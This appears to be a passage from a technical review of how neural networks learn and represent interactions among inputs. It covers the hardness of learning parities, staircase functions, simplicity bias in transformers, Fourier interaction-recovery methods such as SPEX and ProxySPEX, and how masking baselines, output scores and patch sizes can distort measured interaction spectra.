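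### Why parities are hard to learn

A parity function is a single Fourier term. It multiplies the inputs in some set of size k, so the output is 1 if an even number of them are off and −1 if an odd number are. Its degree is exactly k. Flipping any input in the set flips the output, and if the inputs are random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer. The network sees random inputs with the correct outputs, and has to work out which of the d inputs belong to the set. (This literature writes d for the number of inputs.)

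A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a parity. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve the resulting system quickly if the labels contain no errors. The difficulty comes from learning by gradients. A gradient averages over many examples, and on random inputs any two different parities are uncorrelated. Until the network has begun to find the right set of input bits, its gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever set is correct. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this argument to any class of nearly pairwise independent targets, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned.

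Gradient descent can still learn parities of small sets, but the number of examples it needs rises steeply with the size of the set. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn a parity of fixed size k from roughly d^(k−1) examples, where d is the total number of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 examples for three inputs out of 100, a million for four and 100 million for five. The network seems to make no progress for most of training. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), Barak and colleagues showed that gradient descent gradually amplifies the relevant inputs during this plateau.

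Stochastic gradient descent with large batches and limited numerical precision cannot learn the parity of k out of d inputs in a polynomial number of steps if both k and d−k grow with d, as they do when k is about half of d. This holds for fully connected networks with any initial weights that treat the inputs alike. The proof relies on the number of possible sets, whose parities are all uncorrelated with each other. With 50 inputs, there are 19,600 sets of size 3 but about 1.3 × 10^14 of size 25.

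The same argument does not apply to nearly full sets. There are again only 19,600 sets of size 47, and just one of size 50, so a learner told to expect the full parity would have nothing to learn.

### Nearly full parities and the initial weights

Abbe and colleagues show that whether gradient descent can learn these parities depends on the network's initial weights. For two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, they prove that:

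- If the initial hidden weights are randomly chosen to be exactly 1 or −1, a network of polynomial size can learn any parity that leaves out a fixed number of inputs, with perfect accuracy. For the full parity, a single gradient step on the output weights is enough, given on the order of d⁴ hidden units.
- For the full parity, learning still succeeds if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to C/d, for some constant C, is added to each weight.
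- If the initial weights are purely Gaussian, noisy gradient descent stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy after any polynomial number of steps. This applies to every parity on at least half of the inputs, including the full one.

Their analysis also implies that learning the full parity fails when the noise added to the ±1 weights has a large enough constant standard deviation. They leave open what happens for standard deviations between C/d and this level. The proofs of failure use the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the correct answer and the network's output, so they do not cover every common way of training.

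The ±1 weights help because they give each hidden unit a sum that determines the full parity. A hidden unit first adds up w_i·x_i over all d inputs. If every weight is 1 or −1, this sum equals d minus twice the number of inputs that differ in sign from their weight. Each additional mismatch lowers the sum by 2 and flips the parity, so the correct answer alternates as the sum goes through d, d−2, d−4 and so on. The output layer has to combine many units to recover the answer.

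Noise in the weights blurs this alternation. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ, the sum over d inputs typically shifts by σ√d, which matters once it is comparable to the spacing of 2. For 50 inputs, the shift is 1.4 at σ = 0.2 and 7 at σ = 1. This rough calculation suggests that the change might happen when σ is near 1/√d, well above the noise level that the proof covers.

The experiments fit this explanation. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 inputs, repeating each run with seven random seeds. Accuracy fell as σ rose, though the networks still learned something at 0.1 and 0.2. With more inputs, they learned nothing at those noise levels. Networks with other discrete weights also failed to learn. If some weights are 0, those inputs don't affect the sum. If weights can be ±1 or ±2, flipping an input with weight ±2 changes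 the sum by 4, which moves it past a value with the opposite answer and breaks the alternation.

The full parity is hard to learn even though a small network can represent it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tensor networks, which compute an output by multiplying small arrays of numbers in a tree. Such a network with two-dimensional connections can compute the full parity, and under the paper's assumptions its loss has no bad local minima. But from a "halfway" solution, every path that lowers the loss has order at least n/2, so the loss surface is extremely flat there.

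### A similar curve with a different cause

With ±1 initial weights, parities of low or high degree are learnable, but those of intermediate degree are not. This resembles the U-shaped spectra of Deng and colleagues, and both theories involve binomial coefficients, which are largest for intermediate values. But in the proof for parities, the coefficients count the sets of inputs that the target could depend on, whereas in the gradient-cancellation theorem they count the contexts in which a researcher could measure a pair's interaction.

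The right-hand end of the parity curve also disappears under most common choices of initial weights. With Gaussian weights, a parity is learnable only when it involves a small set of inputs. If the same mechanism produced the U shape in image networks, their high-order interactions should depend on whether the initial weights were discrete, and nothing in the published spectra suggests this.

Calculating the context-order spectrum of a parity makes the difference clearer. For two inputs in the set, the joint effect in any context is 4 or −4, with the sign depending on which of the set's other members are on. For a parity of three inputs, only one other member matters, and averaging over contexts gives

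|I^(m)(i,j)| = 4·|1 − 2m/(n−2)|.

This strength is 4 at the lowest and highest orders and zero in the middle. For the full parity, every context of the same size has the same sign, so the strength is 4 at every order. Yet the parity of three inputs is easy to learn, while the full parity is very hard to learn from Gaussian weights. A dip at middle orders is therefore a poor guide to which functions are hard to learn by gradient descent.

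### Why large terms are easier with smaller ones

Degree alone does not determine how hard a function is to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of degree 4:

- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4
- x1x2x3x4

A two-layer network can learn the first, called a staircase, in about d steps of gradient descent, but needs about d³ for the second. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 100 steps compared with a million. In the staircase, the term x1 gives the network an immediate signal about the first input. Once its weights respond to x1, the term x1x2 gives a clear signal about x2, and so on. The single product has no lower-order terms to learn first, so the network has to find all four inputs together.

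The leap of a function measures this. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1 or 2, except for some choices of coefficients. They prove a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks that train one layer at a time. For on/off inputs, the general rule is still a conjecture, though simulations support it.

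In one simulation with 100 inputs, they trained a network on the sum of the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus, as the network learned the terms from lowest to highest degree. Each term adds at most five inputs to the one before, so learning should take about d⁴ steps, where d is the number of inputs. A single product of 14 inputs would need about d^13. High-degree terms can therefore be learnable in practice when lower-degree terms lead up to them.

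This gives a reason why networks might learn small interactions first that does not involve noise in their parameters, whereas Ren and colleagues use such noise to explain the second phase of their two-phase dynamics. But the theory assumes random, independent inputs, and the order of learning depends on the target having smaller terms that overlap with the larger ones.

The preference for low degrees can also affect how a network handles inputs outside its training data. Suppose that x2 is always 1 during training. The functions x1 and x1x2 then agree on every training example but differ when x2 is −1. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that gradient descent favours the lower-degree function in multilayer perceptrons and transformers, and reports experiments that closely follow this pattern.

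A low-degree solution is not always better. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-Degree Spectral Bias*, also found that networks tend to learn lower degrees. When they added a training penalty to counteract this tendency, the networks generalized significantly better than standard ones on four datasets. This is evidence against a general rule that higher-order interactions mean overfitting, although Fourier degree and set order are different measures.

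Part of the preference may also come from the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that networks with random weights already tend to represent functions of a certain complexity, which is low with common components such as ReLUs. Similarly, image networks have U-shaped spectra before training.

### Word interactions in increasing order

Natural text has no known target function, so showing that language models learn small interactions first requires a different method. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) created "clones" of a text collection, each keeping only interactions up to a chosen size.

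To make a clone, the researchers trained a simplified transformer to fill in missing words. Its attention weights depend only on word positions, and it squares the values passed between layers. A model with L layers can therefore combine groups of up to 2^(L−1) + 1 words, which is 3, 9 and 33 words for two, four and six layers. The researchers then used each model to rewrite test sentences, repeatedly replacing one word at a time.

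They trained a standard four-layer BERT-style model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured its loss on the clones during training. The losses on all clones fell together until about step 6,000. On the 3-word clone, the loss barely changed after 10,000 steps, and on the 9-word clone it levelled off after about 30,000. On the 33-word clone, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. The model showed the same sequence on Wikipedia articles. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word, stopped improving on the low-order clones within 500 steps but continued to improve on the higher-order ones.

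This experiment independently supports the idea that networks add larger interactions later. It comes from outside Zhang's group and does not involve choosing ten words or extracting AND and OR terms. Order here refers to interactions in the statistics of the text, so the experiment measures what the model has learned about those statistics rather than the interactions behind a single output.

However, the clones also differ in how much they resemble English. A sample from the 3-word clone includes "He was very hungry lion the with not could play". A model that is becoming better at real stories might stop improving on such text because it is unnatural. The 33-word clone is closer to real text, so by the same explanation the model would improve on it for longer. Damaging real sentences to different degrees without limiting interaction size would help separate the two explanations. Rende and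 colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling may leave unintended correlations in the clones.

The sequence may also come from the data. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The choice of optimizer also matters. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proves that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss, has a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent when training transformers. The paper identifies this difference as a key reason for the method's better generalization.

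### Interactions in long texts

A text of 500 words has more than 20 million possible combinations of three words and 250 billion of five, so researchers cannot test them one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that Fourier coefficients are easy to find if only a few are large. It masks the text in patterns that add the coefficients together in 256 groups, and does this for three different groupings. If a group contains one large coefficient, systematic changes to the masks flip its sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals.

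The table gives some of their results for film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered terms reproduce when a random half of the input is masked. The last column gives the best result for a method that scores each word or sentence separately.

| Text | Number of inputs | Coefficients found | R² with interactions | R² without |
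|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (words) | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews (words) | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Reviews (words) | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP (words) | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

About 100 of more than 10^77 coefficients explain three quarters of the variation for reviews of 256 to 511 words. This is strong evidence that a few terms account for much of the output, but most of the explained variation comes from words acting separately. For DROP passages of similar length, interactions raise R² by only 0.04, and about half of the variation remains unexplained.

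The method also finds fewer coefficients as texts get longer, although longer texts have more possible combinations. R² falls too, so the drop in coefficients probably reflects what the method can detect as well as how the model works.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer, perhaps because these words recall the usual version of the puzzle.

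On HotpotQA, SPEX was better than other interaction methods at recovering the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that these annotations are flat lists, which do not record how the marked sentences combine. The result therefore shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but is weaker evidence that it finds the right interactions among them.

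### Large interactions and their subsets

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model to reach the same accuracy. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough for both film reviews and image captions.

The method relies on the assumption that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. To test this, Butler and colleagues listed the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one input at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining set was also on the list. For 20 reviews and 20 captioned images, the remaining set was on the list in more than 80% of cases. They could also build nearly every set on the list by starting from the empty set and adding one input at a time, without leaving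 the list.

This looks like the staircase structure that makes high-degree functions learnable, but some of it comes from describing the model by its Fourier expansion. The AND of three words is a single dividend with no smaller interactions, yet its Fourier expansion has eight coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the three words, so it would score 100% on this test. Single words also pass almost every time, because removing the word leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. Repeating the test with dividends, and only for sets of three or more words, would show whether the model itself builds large interactions from smaller ones.

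The finding that interactions mostly involve few inputs also depends partly on the methods. Kang and colleagues set the strength of their error-correcting code to 5, on the grounds that the degree is usually below 5. Recovery is guaranteed only if the degree plus the number of errors in the decoded signal is at most 5. The guarantee therefore allows three errors for a pair and none for a set of five, and it doesn't cover larger sets. Butler and colleagues used SPEX to obtain the coefficients for their subset test, so the test has the same limitation.

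ProxySPEX has no fixed limit of this kind, but its trees choose one input at a time according to how much it reduces the error. No single input reduces the error on an isolated parity, so the trees have no basis for choosing the first one. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-input terms, with none of the terms' subsets included. ProxySPEX is therefore weakest on the same kind of function that is hard to learn by gradient descent. Language models may contain few such terms because they are hard to learn, but ProxySPEX cannot confirm this because it would miss them.

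Large ANDs are also hard to detect because, as in Ren and colleagues' regression, random masking seldom leaves all their members visible. With half of the words masked, a ten-word AND adds about 1/256 as much variation to the output as a single word with an equally large effect. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), ProxySPEX keeps just enough coefficients to cover 95% of the total squared size. It could therefore easily discard a ten-word AND that strongly affects the answer on the complete text.

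Listing every interaction avoids these search problems but is practical only for a small number of variables. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce language models' outputs on all masked versions of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that most interactions are near zero across several models and datasets. These results support sparsity without assuming that large interactions are absent, but they cannot show whether sparsity holds for inputs of hundreds of words.

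### Interactions among attention heads

The units can also be attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each transformer layer contains several heads, and researchers can switch them off as they would mask words. Butler and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group, and measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random selections of heads.

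Interactions accounted for a larger share of the squared Fourier coefficients in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Butler and colleagues then used the results to decide which heads to remove. On the 111 remaining questions, the reduced models were more accurate than models reduced by scoring each head separately.

The experiment may create some of the interactions within layers. After switching off heads, the researchers multiplied the layer's output by the total number of heads divided by the number still active. Removing one head therefore changes the influence of all the remaining heads in that layer, even if the heads work independently. This does not explain why interactions increase with depth, but later layers could be more sensitive to the rescaling. Accuracy also adds a threshold, since removing a head may change the score only when the model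 is close to changing its answer. Repeating the measurement without rescaling, and with the probability of the correct answer as the score, would address both concerns.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how Pythia-14M, a very small language model, uses context to work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Early in training, at step 2,000, switching off two attention heads in the third layer together did much more damage than switching off either one alone, possibly because each head can partly compensate for the loss of the other. If the joint damage exceeds the sum of the damage from switching off each head separately, the interaction between them is negative, as in an OR.

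However, finding important heads may not require estimating interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads separately to find those that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. With 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, the method performed about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual budget, so it might have done better with more. But even a model whose heads interact strongly can have a few heads that stand out individually.

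## How masking, output scale and input grouping affect the results

Before computing an order spectrum, a researcher must choose what replaces a masked input, which number to use as the network's score and how to divide the input into units. Each choice can shift measured interaction strength from one order to another, even if the network stays the same.

### Half-masked images and the training data

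An image network trained on complete photographs may never have processed a half-masked one, and its training loss doesn't directly constrain its output for such images. But every interaction at a middle context order depends on these outputs.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how networks respond to missing patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For a ResNet-50, they blacked out patches 16 pixels wide. With half of the patches black, the network's predictions shifted from a fairly even spread over the categories to a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter of the image masked, the changed predictions had little to do with the originals. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first, so lost information can't be the main cause.

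A vision transformer processes an image as a set of tokens, one for each patch, so a researcher can drop the tokens of missing patches without replacing them. With this method, a small transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related category. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer too, the bias was weaker than in the ResNet but stronger than when they dropped tokens.

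These results apply fairly directly to the bottleneck measurements. The bias also appeared in ResNet-18 and VGG-16, both in the 2021 survey, and masking with the dataset's average colour gave much the same results as masking with black. The choice of colour still matters for individual images. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that scores the importance of each patch by masking, with eight mask colours. For the ResNet-50, the top patches under two colours agreed little more than random selections would. An interaction is a difference between masking effects, so it is unlikely to be more stable than they are.

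### How masks alone could produce a U shape

Masking creates an artificial edge wherever a visible patch borders a masked one, and it creates the most edges at the middle orders. A 16-by-16 grid has 480 borders between adjacent patches. On average, about 46 of them become artificial edges when 13 or 243 patches are visible, and about 241 do when 128 are visible.

Suppose each artificial edge lowers the score by 0.1. Two adjacent patches have an edge between them only when exactly one of them is visible, so this edge adds 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.2 to their joint effect in every context. The network would appear to combine the two patches even if it never used their contents together. If each further edge did less damage than the last, because the network already responded to the picture as if it were a crossword, the joint effect would shrink where edges are numerous. It would remain large when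 few or most patches are visible, producing a U-shaped spectrum.

This is a hypothesis, not a published finding. The U shape exists before training, so a learned association with crosswords can't explain it at that stage. Edges might, because random filters also respond to them. Measuring J^(m) on a transformer with dropped tokens would avoid the artificial edges. If the dip remained, it would need another explanation.

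The lowest and highest orders have a separate weakness, because each depends on a single unusual comparison. At order 0, every pair's joint effect includes v(∅), the score on a completely blank image. Suppose a network adds up separate contributions from the visible patches, except that a blank image scores 3 less than this rule predicts. Every pair then has an interaction of −3 at order 0 and none at any other order. The published curves are also high at 0.05n, so an odd score on the blank image can't explain the whole left side of the U.

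### Choosing a better baseline value

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose that baseline values should remove the interactions that involve the masked inputs without creating new ones. They masked random parts of 20 MNIST digits and 20 CIFAR-10 images and measured the total strength of the interactions that remained. They subtracted the strength found in white noise, then divided by the strength in the original image.

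| Replacement for masked parts | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average value, which Deng and colleagues use, did second best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10. The ratios include more than error, since the parts that remain visible should keep their interactions. The comparison also favours the learned values, because the researchers chose them to reduce interactions.

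Ren and colleagues prove that, for a product of inputs, m′ wrong baseline values can split a single large interaction into as many as 2^m′ interactions of the same or lower set order. For example, if the score is the product of ten inputs that all equal 1, a baseline value of 0 gives only one interaction, which has set order 10. With a baseline value of 0.2, masking removes only 80% of each input, and the strengths at set orders 6 to 10 become 0.09, 0.20, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.11. At 0.5, the spectrum is a symmetric spindle that peaks at set order 5, much like the spectrum of an untrained network.

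The spectrum by context order changes less. With a baseline value of 0, a pair in this product interacts only at order 8, the highest. With a baseline of 0.5, the pair's interaction is 0.25 at order 8 and halves with each lower order, so it still increases with order.

Ren and colleagues use their theorem to search for better baseline values. If wrong values create extra low-order interactions, the right values should minimize them. In practice, the search penalizes the effects of single variables in small contexts, with up to 0.2n variables for images and 0.5n for tabular data. On 100 artificial functions whose correct baseline values were known, it recovered about 98% of those values. A value counted as correct if it was closer to the right answer (0 or 1) than to the wrong one.

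For real images, there is no known answer to check the search's result against. The search also assumes that the simplest description is the true one, but a network might use many small interactions. Because the search suppresses low-order interactions, a spectrum computed with its baseline values is not evidence that the network itself relies more on high-order ones.

### A majority vote on different output scales

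The choice of score can affect the results even when masking is well defined. One example is a majority vote of eleven inputs, which outputs 1 if at least six are on and 0 otherwise.

Each pair of inputs interacts at only two adjacent context orders, as in the earlier threshold example with twelve variables. The interaction is +1 at order 4, where both members have to be on to win, and −1 at order 5, where either is enough. These are the two middle orders, since a pair has nine other inputs as context. If the score is instead the number of votes, each input adds 1 whatever the others do, so there are no interactions.

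A single artificial neuron can compute this vote by adding up the eleven inputs, subtracting 5.5 and outputting 1 if the result is positive. This neuron and the networks trained to favour middle orders show that neural networks can represent middle-order interactions despite the bottleneck.

A smoother neuron makes the example more like real classifiers. Let k be the number of inputs that are on, and suppose the neuron outputs the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−2(k−5.5))). The table gives a pair's interaction for four ways of reading the same neuron. At the orders not shown, all interactions are below 0.04 in absolute value.

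| Score | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| p | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| log p | −0.22 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| log[p/(1−p)] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-odds in the last row equal 2(k − 5.5), which is a plain sum. The bottleneck papers mostly use log-odds, which would show no interactions in this neuron. Log p, the score used in the 2021 study of adversarial attacks, gives only middle-order interactions. Multiplying the score by a constant leaves a normalized spectrum unchanged, but taking a logarithm or applying a threshold can change its shape completely.

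Log-odds can also create interactions when there are more than two categories. They are roughly the raw score of the correct category minus that of the highest-scoring wrong category. Suppose every raw score is a plain sum over patches, but the highest-scoring wrong category changes from "crossword" to a similar animal once half the image is visible. The slope of the log-odds then changes at that point, which produces negative interactions at the middle orders. These would fill in a dip in the spectrum, so the choice of score can hide a dip as well as create one.

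### Patch size and the choice of patches

Set order counts the units in an interaction, so it depends on how large the units are. If a network recognizes a shape from eight pixels in a single patch, recognizing it involves no interaction between patches. If the same pixels fall in two patches, the interaction has set order 2, and if they fall in eight, it has set order 8. A finer grid can therefore raise the measured order even when the network's rule stays the same.

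Patch size also changes how unnatural the masked images look. Jain and colleagues found the bias toward unrelated categories with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, although it was weaker for very large ones. This may be partly because larger patches create fewer artificial edges. In a half-masked image 224 pixels wide, 16-pixel patches produce about 2,900 pixels of edge between visible and masked areas, while 56-pixel patches produce about 700.

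Ren and colleagues masked at most ten patches in the two-phase experiments, which left at least 84% of the grid visible and kept the input closer to a complete image. However, this masking limit also makes large interactions appear at lower set orders, often much lower. If a network used an AND of six of the 36 central patches, it would appear as order 1 or 2 in 68% of draws and as order 6 in about one draw in 10,000. Measured orders are lowered in the same way at every stage of training, so comparisons over time are safer than statements about how many patches a network combines.

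The 2021 survey's choice of nearby pairs is equally restrictive. On a 16-by-16 grid, only 8% of all pairs lie within two patches of each other, and 18% of those nearby pairs share a border, where an artificial edge can form. The score's decomposition sums over all pairs, so a spectrum computed only from nearby pairs can't be used to determine which orders contribute most to the output.

Deng and colleagues also measured only correctly classified images, which tend to have a higher v(N), the score on the intact image. This score is used to calculate every pair's interaction at the highest context order, but not at lower orders. If two images have the same score under every mask, but one scores 2 higher when intact, all of its highest-order interactions are 2 higher. Measuring a random sample of images, including misclassified ones, would show how much the selection raises the right-hand end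 of the U.

### Salience thresholds and sampling error

Spectra by set order usually leave out small interactions, and the cutoff differs between papers. The two-phase experiments used a cutoff of 3% of the average change in score. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* used 5% of the largest interaction for language models and 10% for a small network trained on tabular data.

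A cutoff can remove most of a spectrum. Suppose masking all ten variables changes the score by 1. Each single variable has an effect of 0.05, and each of the 252 sets of five has a dividend of 0.02 or −0.02. The sets of five have about ten times the total strength of the single variables (5.04 against 0.5), but a cutoff at 3% of the score change deletes all of them and leaves only the first-order effects.

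At the highest orders, by contrast, noise can pass the cutoff. Random errors of 0.1% in each masked score give the dividend of a ten-variable set a typical error of 3.2%. In the two-phase experiments, Ren and colleagues allow for this by shifting each masked score during extraction, by up to 2% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅), to shorten the list. This may remove noise, but it can also remove real effects that are small and numerous.

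None of these problems would show up as sampling error. When Deng and colleagues repeated their calculation with new pairs and contexts, the estimates changed little, but both calculations used the same baseline values, score and grid. Drawing more contexts makes an estimate of J^(m) more precise but does not make J^(m) a better measure of how the network handles an intact image.

### The case for the measurements

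Defenders of these methods can point first to their mathematical properties. Deng and colleagues list five for I^(m):

- **Linearity:** if one score is the sum of two others, its interactions are the sums of theirs.
- **Nullity:** a variable that adds the same amount in every context has no interactions.
- **Commutativity:** the interaction of i with j equals that of j with i.
- **Symmetry:** two variables with the same role have the same interactions with any third variable.
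- **Efficiency:** the weighted interactions and single-variable effects add up to the whole score.

These properties rule out many arbitrary formulas, and a measure without them would be hard to interpret. But they don't determine which score v(S) to use. For the majority vote, all five hold whether the score is the outcome, which gives a spectrum with only middle orders, or the number of votes, which gives no interactions.

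The second argument is that dividends reproduce the network's score on every masked input. They do so for any function, so the fit guarantees only that the list of interactions is complete. The fit would hold even if the network treated half-masked photographs as a different kind of input.

A match to the scores is more informative when the list of interactions is short, because a random function would need a long one. Ren and colleagues tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. For 85% to 90% of the sentences, the average score rose as more words became visible, which is a condition of their sparsity theorem. Those sentences had on average 29 to 51 salient interactions out of 1,024, depending on the model. The other sentences had 43 to 80, which is still a small share, so sparsity does not depend entirely on the theorem's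 conditions.

This is good evidence that these models respond to masked sentences in a fairly simple way, but it doesn't show that every useful computation has a short list of interactions. Ren and colleagues name exceptions, including parities, large ORs, periodic functions and noisy outputs. The majority vote is another exception. Although its rule takes one line to state, all 1,024 sets of six or more inputs have a nonzero dividend, and the summed strength is greatest for sets of eight inputs.

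The third argument is that the same spectra recur across architectures and kinds of data, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one network. However, the method could still be producing them in every network, because Jain and colleagues found the masking bias in five kinds of convolutional network, including one with adversarial training.

### Checks for a reported spectrum

A reader can ask for most of the following without requiring any new training:

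- The network's accuracy and most common predictions on masked inputs at each context order. If half-masked animals become mazes, the middle of the spectrum describes the network's response to mazes.
- Spectra for at least two replacements, such as the average colour and a blurred image, and for dropped tokens where the architecture allows it.
- Spectra for the raw category score, the log-odds and the probability.
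- A second patch size, a sample of distant pairs and some misclassified inputs.
- Raw strengths alongside normalized ones and, for set order, the curve without a cutoff, both as a sum and as an average over sets.
- The same measurement on an untrained network, a random function and a function of known order, such as the majority vote.

Internal components need the same checks and some further ones. Ren and colleagues used zero as the masking value in the two-phase experiments on images. Zero is natural for a single unit just after a ReLU, where it means the unit has not responded, but a patch of zeros across all channels may be as unusual as a grey square in a photograph. Zero has no such natural meaning for an attention head. The head's output may include a constant part that later layers use, and setting the output to zero removes this part along with any information about the input. Researchers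 should therefore compare masking with zeros to masking with the head's average output and with its output on an unrelated input.

The researcher also has to state whether later components recompute their outputs after an earlier one is switched off. Suppose head B copies head A's output, and the score is 1 when B passes this on and 0 otherwise. If B recomputes, the score is 1 only when both heads are on, so the pair has an interaction of 1. If the researcher holds B at the output it had on the intact input, the score is 1 whenever B is on, so the interaction is 0.
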